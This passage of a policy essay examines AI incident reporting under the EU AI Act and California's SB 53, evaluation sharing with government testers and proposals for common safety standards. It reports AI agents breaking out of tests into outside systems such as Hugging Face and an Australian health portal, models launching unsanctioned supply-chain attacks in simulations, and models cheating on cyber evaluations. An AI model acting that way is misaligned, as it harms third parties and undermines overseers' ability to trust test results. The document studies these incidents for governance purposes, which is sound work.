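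The case for reporting is stronger under the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has also said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. But neither the Code nor the guidance can add a new type of harm to the Act. If a developer argued in court that a breach without serious harm was not reportable, the judges would have to interpret Article 3(49). This uncertainty helps explain why Herbosch and Hannes Bastians concluded that OpenAI had to report the breach, while Hennis doubted it.

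Other official guidance helps little. The European Commission (2025) drafted detailed guidance on serious incidents, but it covers a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems under Article 73 and expressly excludes Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* discusses a mismatch in the Act itself. The definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system, meaning a product or tool built with AI, while Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying model. In a test like OpenAI's, the model and the software that lets it act probably make up a system, but the Act was not written with this case in mind.

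The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is harder to fit into the definition. If it affected anyone's rights, most of those people were outside the EU, and location seems to matter to the Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted to know whether the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Yet the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, as act legal lists it, has no geographical limit. Because the law is this unclear, a developer could notify the AI Office about one breach and file no formal report on another without clearly violating the Act.

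### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Even a serious incident may fall outside the Act, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act applies.

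There are three arguments that it does. The first comes from Commission officials who, according to Faisal, think the exemption no longer protects a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the lab, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

The second argument comes from Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, which describes a duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Reporting only incidents that arise from use would leave out "development". But a recital helps courts interpret the Act and does not create duties by itself, and "development" could mean further work on a model that is already on the market.

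The third argument is that some of the models were apparently already on the market, and an exemption for work done before release fits unreleased models much better. Faisal lists Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in the Anthropic breaches, alongside an unreleased internal model, and OpenAI's breach also involved both released and unreleased models. If only this argument succeeded, though, a developer would have to report a breach by a released model but not the same breach by a more capable model it planned to release next month.

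California's law has no comparable exemption. It covers incidents during internal use, and its only exception for testing applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception. The Hugging Face breach was not reportable in California because nobody was injured, and it may not have been reportable in the EU because it happened during a test. A law with the EU's broader definition of harm and California's coverage of testing would be much more likely to cover it.

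### Few binding duties elsewhere

The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the EU but not the United States or China, had 27 operative provisions on reporting serious AI incidents at the end of July 2026. "Operative" here includes recommendations and plans to set up a reporting system. Of the 27:

- 19 state no consequence for failing to report
- 9 apply to the companies that provide AI models or systems
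- 3 of those 9 are binding and in force, all of them in EU law
- 3 state both a deadline and a consequence, two in EU law and one in a rule for Brazil's courts

Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample had a binding duty to report a serious incident.

Some countries with many AI rules have few or none on incident reporting. Australia had 45 provisions across the four areas of AI governance that the researchers studied, but only two covered incident reporting. The one that applies to providers is non-binding guidance, so no AI-specific Australian law required OpenAI to tell anyone when its model entered the Medicare portal in June. The United Arab Emirates had 32 provisions, none of them on incident reporting.

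Some countries send AI incidents through older reporting systems instead. India's cybersecurity agency, for example, requires notification within six hours, including for AI-assisted attacks. South Korea has a binding law on advanced AI, but the country's only incident-reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Using an existing system is quick, and its regulator already has powers over the companies involved. But the system keeps its original reporting triggers. If an AI model behaves dangerously without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious payment, a company may have nothing to report.

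These figures count provisions rather than reports, and one good law could matter more than a dozen weak ones. They also predate the public disclosure of the Medicare breach. South Korea was already consulting on further rules for its most advanced AI models.

### Information requests and possible cases in Europe

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including the powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office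 also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it no longer depends entirely on developers to report incidents.

The requests about the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said they addressed security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had already read what the companies disclosed voluntarily and found it insufficient. Virkkunen also cited more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents at frontier developers in 2026, Faisal reports. That count gives a rough indication of how many events a law with a lower threshold might cover.

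A request for information differs from a formal proceeding, though some news coverage called the request an investigation. In a request, the Commission asks a company for documents and explanations without accusing it of breaking the law, but it can fine the company for incorrect or misleading answers. In a formal proceeding, the Commission examines a suspected violation and can fine the company for the violation itself.

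On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc, who summarised the report two days later, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding against either company.

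If the cases go ahead, they may not settle what developers have to report. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and the duty to assess risks is separate from the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission could win such a case without deciding whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident. It would still have to address the research exemption, and a ruling on that would also affect reporting.

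### OpenAI's call for a stricter California law

In a LinkedIn post on August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a system or obtained confidential data. It also called for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

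Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a suspicion that the request would help OpenAI keep its lead. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the article, said competitors may lack the resources to absorb such costs. The request could also improve OpenAI's reputation with regulators and investors after the Hugging Face breach.

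How much the proposal would protect OpenAI from competition depends on who has to comply. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's heavier duties do, they would spare start-ups with revenue below $500 million. The rivals affected would be the richest ones, such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford monitoring. If the duties applied to every frontier developer, it would be much more reasonable to suspect OpenAI of trying to limit competition. Even a self-interested proposal can be good, though, and this one addresses a real weakness, since companies can't report incidents they don't detect.

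However, requiring better monitoring would give the government little more information unless California also lowered its reporting threshold. If the state left its definition of a critical safety incident unchanged, OpenAI might detect the next breach sooner and still have no duty to report it.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, at least nine days before the company's post asked for a law on monitoring for this kind of event. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 20 days after the post. Whoever wrote the post may not have known about the breach, but the delay is a reason to require companies to warn victims as well as monitor.

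### What the legal duties added

The EU duty gave the AI Office a reason to expect a report and the power to follow up. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but it's impossible to say whether it would have done so without the law, since it also told the public. The AI Office's power to ask for more information than the companies had volunteered probably made a bigger difference. METR investigated the same breach without that power.

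California's incident reporting duty added nothing in the Hugging Face case. It might still have encouraged OpenAI to keep better records or respond more carefully, but there is no evidence either way.

Neither law would have fixed the slowest part of the Medicare case. Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to do that. Suppose each deadline had applied from August 12:

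| Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois from 2027) | August 15 |
| 5 days (the EU Code, for cybersecurity breaches) | August 17 |
| 15 days (California) | August 27 |

All three dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI's email to Services Australia on September 10. But the reports would have gone to officials in Albany, Springfield, Brussels or Sacramento, and Services Australia could have remained unaware of the weakness in its portal. A report under the EU Code has to identify the victim, but neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires the developer to warn the victim. SB 53 allows but doesn't require officials to pass reports to other parts of government.

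Developers sometimes notified affected organisations without a legal duty to do so. Faisal reports that Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 after finding its three breaches, and notified the affected organisations on July 27. Faisal also reports that OpenAI announced on October 1 that it had contacted more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents might have entered. By then, Australia's prime minister had publicly criticised OpenAI for its handling of the Medicare breach.

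Under both laws, as in a voluntary scheme, the developer is usually the first to decide whether an incident meets the threshold. A developer that gets this wrong under a legal duty risks a fine, but only if an authority finds out about the incident. The AI Office knew to ask about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents because both had become public in July. Under either law, an incident that a developer judges to be below the threshold and tells nobody about could stay hidden unless an employee reports it or an inspector finds it in the company's records.

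## Sharing model evaluations

Testing a model can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The developer chooses when to run them and can decide in advance who will see the results.

"Evaluation sharing" can mean that a developer publishes its own results, exchanges tests or results with a rival, or gives outside testers access to its model.

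| Practice | What an outsider can check | What the developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Whether the figures fit together and match the company's earlier promises | Tests that went badly, the exact version tested, how hard the company tried |
| Exchange with a rival | Whether a competitor's staff find the same problems | Unreleased models, internal records, anything the two companies agree to leave out |
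| Access for outside testers | Whether independent tests support the developer's claims | Other versions, internal uses of the model, access to the next model |

Evaluation results depend on how hard the tester tries, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt. A developer that allows one attempt per task can truthfully report a success rate of 10%. If it allows 20 independent attempts, the model will succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The second figure is more relevant to safety because an attacker can try as often as the budget allows, but the first makes the model look safer to the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar effect in practice. Standard tests cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and raising the cap changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed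 of progress.

The choice of which test results to publish also matters, because a developer can publish only the reassuring ones without saying anything false. If it runs five independent tests, each with a 70% chance of an alarming result, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) that at least one will look reassuring.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each evaluated the other's public models and published the findings at the same time. They looked for sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing and oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. The companies tested the models through special API access with relaxed security filters, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish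 joint alignment tests*.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including in scenarios about biological weapons and terrorism. Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions.

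The exercise revealed information that might not have come out through ordinary publication, since developers have little reason to publicize findings like these about their own products. But the exercise had serious limits. The scenarios were simulated, and because filters were relaxed, the results did not show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The companies also tested only models already on the market, perhaps partly for fear of antitrust law, so the findings came too late to affect their release.

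Anthropic and OpenAI controlled the timing and publication of their tests, and either could have refused to take part. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. The dispute may have been unrelated to the tests, but it shows that a company testing a rival's model depends on the rival's permission.

### Government testing agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Britain's AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta appear in none of these announcements, although both belong to the Frontier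 Model Forum.

The American agreements cover tests before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. These versions are useful because a refusal from a public product shows that its safeguards worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

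NIST did not explain in its announcement who chooses the date of a test, who can veto publication or how a developer can withdraw. In practice the developer mostly controls the timing, because it has the only copies of an unreleased model and knows when the model will be ready. No US statute requires it to provide its next model, so it could presumably withdraw without a legal penalty, though it might lose some goodwill with the US government. CAISI also can't order repairs, and NIST describes the result of CAISI's work as "voluntary product improvements".

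AISI's work with developers is also voluntary, but AISI has published results that a developer might have preferred to keep quiet. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The result evidently didn't end the arrangement, because OpenAI gave AISI its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to test in November.

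### What access made possible in November 2026

From November 10 to 13, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not.

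Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

An outsider using the public product could not have learned this, because the product's safeguards would have interfered. The result also let AISI check OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical", the company's term for the most serious level of hacking ability. AISI concluded that the evidence supported the rating. Such a check would be even more useful for a model its developer had rated safe, since a company has much less reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product than to understate it.

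The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company. AISI had also tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the test can't yet show whether they are unusually dangerous or merely the first that AISI tried. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says it expects to test other developers' models later. AISI published its findings on December 1, about two weeks after the model's public launch.

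Results from another tester, Irregular, which was involved in the Gemini breaches, show how much the choice of test can matter. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's own hacking challenges. The newer model's success rate was 30% on medium challenges, up from 15%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely and GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely. A developer free to choose between these results could use real data to describe the newer model as either a steady improvement or a sudden leap.

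### What the law can require

The EU has the strongest legal powers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it is complying with the law, or to investigate serious risks. The developer must then provide access or face a fine. By early December 2026 the Commission had said only that it was requesting information, so its power to evaluate models looks untested.

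California's SB 53 requires disclosure but not outside testing. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a model, and large developers must include their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A large developer's safety framework must also cover the use of outsiders to audit its precautions, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A company could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits, but SB 53 left them out, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

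SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". The advocacy group ARI objects that California left out much of the verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which the report illustrates with the tobacco industry's distortion of the evidence about its products. SB 53's ban on materially false statements would cover an invented test result, but probably not a weak test that was described honestly. Ziosi defends the law as a first step, but accepts that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

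In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's proposed framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, Quartz (2026) reported. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. The spending test would also cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which SB 53 does not count as large developers.

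In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements, two of which concern outside access. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or organisations they license would have to test every frontier model for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could then block a public release or even internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants existing liability for harm to remain in full, so a developer could not use a passed test as a defence in court.

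Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so this part of the proposal would burden it less than a competitor that has none. But the inspectors would have the same access at Anthropic as at other companies, and the government could block Anthropic's models too. That makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden competitors.

### Is compulsory testing worth it?

The main argument for mandatory testing is that developers otherwise control what gets tested and when. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can submit a model after making the important decisions about its release, or withhold a model it expects to do badly. A law could set when testing must happen and require the developer to supply the version it intends to use. It would also cover companies that never signed a voluntary agreement. Amodei, quoted by Stanton, warned that a single company operating unsafely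 could endanger the public even if most others operated safely, and no voluntary agreement can rule that out.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them. Compulsory outside testing also avoids this problem, because the company can't protect itself by staying ignorant if somebody else runs the tests.

The shortage of expert testers is a serious objection, though. CAISI had done 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since its first agreements. AISI, which the UK government says has the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body, had studied just over 30 systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Testing every significant version of every frontier model, including those in internal use, would take far more people. Licensing private testers, as Amodei suggests, would help, but if developers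 could choose and pay their testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient.

Testing can itself be dangerous. A tester may hold a version of a model with its safeguards removed, which a thief would value more than the public version. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around October 1, after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Irregular's fault had already led to breaches by several developers' models. A law that required more testing without better containment could cause more of the incidents that reporting laws are supposed to reveal. If British law had required AISI's approval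 before every release, the pause would have forced the government either to delay new models or to waive the tests.

The tests are also immature. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Even good tests can become obsolete quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". A statute that named a particular test could be out of date within months, so it would be better for the law to name the risks and let the agency change the tests. This approach is workable for a duty to be tested but less so for a power to block models, because a company could lose a great deal of money over a score that experts still interpret differently.

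Finally, companies may cooperate only as much as the law requires. Developers voluntarily give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and a good test may also need engineers who can explain how the model works. If a law required only "access", a reluctant company could provide just the public API, much as some European banks provided connections that barely worked. A law could specify the model version, the safeguards to remove, the computing power and the help from staff, but Europe's experience with banks suggests that someone would still have to enforce each of those terms.

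### Missing tests and missing incidents

In principle, evaluation sharing needs a mandate less than incident reporting does, because outsiders can notice a missing evaluation but not an unreported incident, as Dye's argument about silence implies. Likewise, they can see which developers have announced a testing agreement, but not which ones are hiding breaches.

Outsiders can test some models without the developer's help. AISI evaluated the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that their hacking ability matched that of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests usually happen after release, though, when it is too late to take the model back. Outsiders also have no comparable way to find out what incidents these models' developers know about.

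Readers can notice a missing test only if they know which tests to expect. There is no agreed list, so a developer that ran ten tests and published only the eight good results would seem to have published everything. A modest legal duty could fix much of this without compulsory outside testing. Developers would have to list every dangerous-capability test they ran, with the model version, the number of attempts, the computing power allowed and the outsiders who had access. They could keep hazardous details confidential, but they would have to submit a false list to hide a test.

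If a company uses a model only internally and the public doesn't know it exists, outsiders won't notice that its evaluation is missing, so the argument for a mandate is nearly as strong as it is for incidents. It may be stronger in one respect, because a test before internal use could prevent a breach that even a prompt incident report would only describe afterwards. Developers already give CAISI some unreleased models voluntarily, but only the developers know how many they haven't shared.

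## Adopting common safety standards

Outsiders would learn little from a legal duty to list every dangerous-capability test if each developer described its tests differently. Developers would need a common standard, a term with two meanings. An information standard specifies how to describe an incident or test result, for example by requiring every report to give the date and model version. A conduct standard specifies how to assess and limit risk, such as which tests a developer must run before a release and which results should stop the release.

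Information standards resemble the interfaces in open banking. Britain's common specification set the format banks use to share an account balance. Software can check whether a message follows the format, and the format becomes more useful as more banks adopt it. A conduct standard is more like a limit on lending. Somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and a bank that observes a strict limit while its rivals don't may lose business to them.

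Conduct standards also need much more interpretation than, for example, a field for the model version, which would need a sentence of explanation at most. One commitment in the EU Code of Practice concerns who within a company manages risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on how to interpret that commitment, with a legal analysis and a checklist. It covers four responsibilities that a developer must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

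Following a conduct standard can also be expensive and slow development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, besides adding new safeguards, paused some internal work on its Astra model until stronger controls were in place. A developer that takes such steps alone may fall behind. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

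### The EU Code: an optional signature and a compulsory duty

The Code is an optional way to meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission maintains that it adds no obligations of its own. Developers that sign its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to write a "state-of-the-art" framework that includes:

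- the points in a model's life at which they will run extra evaluations
- tiers of risk, with criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards they would need at each tier
- estimates of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far

They also promise a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. But each developer chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable.

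The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. The April list had 28 companies. By September, eight of them were no longer listed and one company had joined, but none of the eight was a frontier developer, so the drop probably matters little for safety. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have safety duties.

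According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that refuses to sign the Code must comply with the Act by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The company may face more requests than signatories do for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then be in the same position.

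Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The Commission disputes that the Code goes further than the Act. In practice, a company that rejects the Code may still have to compare its own practices with it.

This arrangement brings in companies that would never have joined a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't make their conduct uniform. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce the rules against definitions that companies partly set themselves and that are hard to compare. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper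 proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Governments could adopt this kind of disclosure standard well before experts agree on what developers should do.

### California: enforcing what developers promise

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write themselves, but it provides no model framework like the Code's. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

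The dispute concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tiers for any of them.

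OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability. It describes that framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as explaining how its practices fit particular laws. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it can't supply the missing one. OpenAI may have assessed the danger internally without publishing a tier. Whether that would satisfy its promise depends on how a court reads the framework. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

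An earlier dispute also concerned OpenAI's own wording. In February the Midas Project alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous".

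The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are writing the standards others use to grade them. This is especially dangerous when the standards are ambiguous, because a company that drafts a vague promise can later choose the most convenient reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks.

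Still, companies' self-written frameworks can bind them to more than California's SB 53 specifies. OpenAI wrote its framework to fit both SB 53 and the EU Code, and the requirement for risk tiers comes from the Code. OpenAI's commitment to risk tiers, made partly to satisfy the Code, may therefore have become enforceable in California.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit these models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the models would have to pass them before deployment in the United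 States. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

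Hassabis would let developers advise on the tests, but he doesn't say they would write the rules. Thomas's proposal, published in April, is closer to FINRA in this respect. Congress would require every large frontier developer to join an industry body, probably the Frontier Model Forum, which would write binding rules. A new government agency would have the final say over those rules.

FINRA shows how such a system can work. Every US brokerage has to belong to it, and it can fine members or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve its main rules. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas argues that a similar body for AI could revise its tests much faster than Congress could, with staff who understood the technology and earned market salaries. Compulsory membership would also keep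 careful companies from being at a disadvantage, because their rivals would face the same costs. A statute could also let companies agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

The main objection is that members may use such a body to protect themselves, or that it may fail to notice what they are doing. Both have happened in American finance. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers, whom FINRA's predecessor was supposed to supervise, avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, when it could have been an eighth, so someone who bought and later sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor also failed to notice the enormous fraud that Bernie Madoff, whose brokerage was a member, ran for years.

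Thomas acknowledges both scandals and points to later reforms, including board seats for the public and a whistleblower office. He thinks a fraudster could hide more easily among FINRA's 3,000 members than among perhaps a dozen AI developers. That is a reasonable answer to the Madoff problem, but a small membership makes collusion easier. Thomas would also give each developer a board seat. If independent directors had to form a majority, as the SEC currently requires at FINRA, a board with 12 developers would need at least 13 directors who understand frontier AI but don't depend on the companies that build it. Giving developers fewer seats might be simpler.

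### The same breach on two forms

Information standards should be easier to agree on, but existing incident report formats differ widely. To design the OECD's format, Perset and colleagues compared four existing systems with 88 possible fields between them. They kept 29 fields and made seven of them compulsory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person filing, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The table compares this format with the EU Code's and the components that Dixon and Frase proposed for a reporting template, as summarised by Sidhu and colleagues.

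| Information | OECD | EU Code | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Optional | Required | Not listed separately |
| AI model or system | Optional | Required | Under "technical data" |
| Harm | Type and severity required | Required | Type and severity |
| Who was affected | Optional | Required | Included |
| Cause | Choice from a list required | Root cause required in the final report | Not listed separately |

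The differences partly reflect who fills in the form. Anyone can file an OECD report, and a victim may not know which model was responsible. The EU Code applies to developers, who usually know. None of these formats seems to have fixed fields for everything that Pustozerova and colleagues wanted to record about AI agents, such as an agent's memory and the tools it used.

The two official formats would have produced quite different records of the Hugging Face breach:

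| | OECD format | EU Code format |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Hugging Face, OpenAI or anyone else | OpenAI |
| Category | Probably "economic/property" harm | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| Model | Blank if Hugging Face filed on July 16 | Named |
| Explanation | Possibly just "direct cause" and a description | Root cause, in the final report |
| Records | One for each person who files | One, with updates |

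If Hugging Face and OpenAI had each filed an OECD report, a researcher might have counted the same incident twice. A search for OpenAI's models would have found only one of the reports. A search by harm type for cybersecurity breaches might have found neither, because the OECD's list has no such category, though filers can choose "other" and type one in. Someone trying to prevent the next breach would also learn more from a root cause than from the words "direct cause". The OECD form does have a box for incidents linked to the interaction of several AI systems, which would help a researcher find other cases of agents working together.

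Even with a shared reporting form, researchers would need to agree on how to count incidents. Google's and Anthropic's models each entered the systems of three organisations in 2026, apparently because of the same fault in an outside firm's tests. That makes six incidents if researchers count victims, two if they count developers and one if they count causes. Changing the counting rule partway through a graph could therefore create a sixfold change in the number of incidents shown, with no change in what happened.

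*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports similar obstacles in existing databases, some of which contain only broad descriptions. Sidhu and colleagues argue that researchers can usefully classify the same incidents in several ways, such as by technical cause or harm. Conflicting legal definitions are a bigger problem because they determine what companies must do.

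### Protocols as well as laws

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI governance needs international technical protocols alongside laws. It says laws should define what companies must achieve, and technical standards should specify how companies demonstrate it. It cites the EU's data protection law, which many companies use ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, to help implement. For AI, the paper proposes a machine-readable file that would accompany each system and describe it in the same terms everywhere. Regulators in different countries could then apply their own rules to the same facts.

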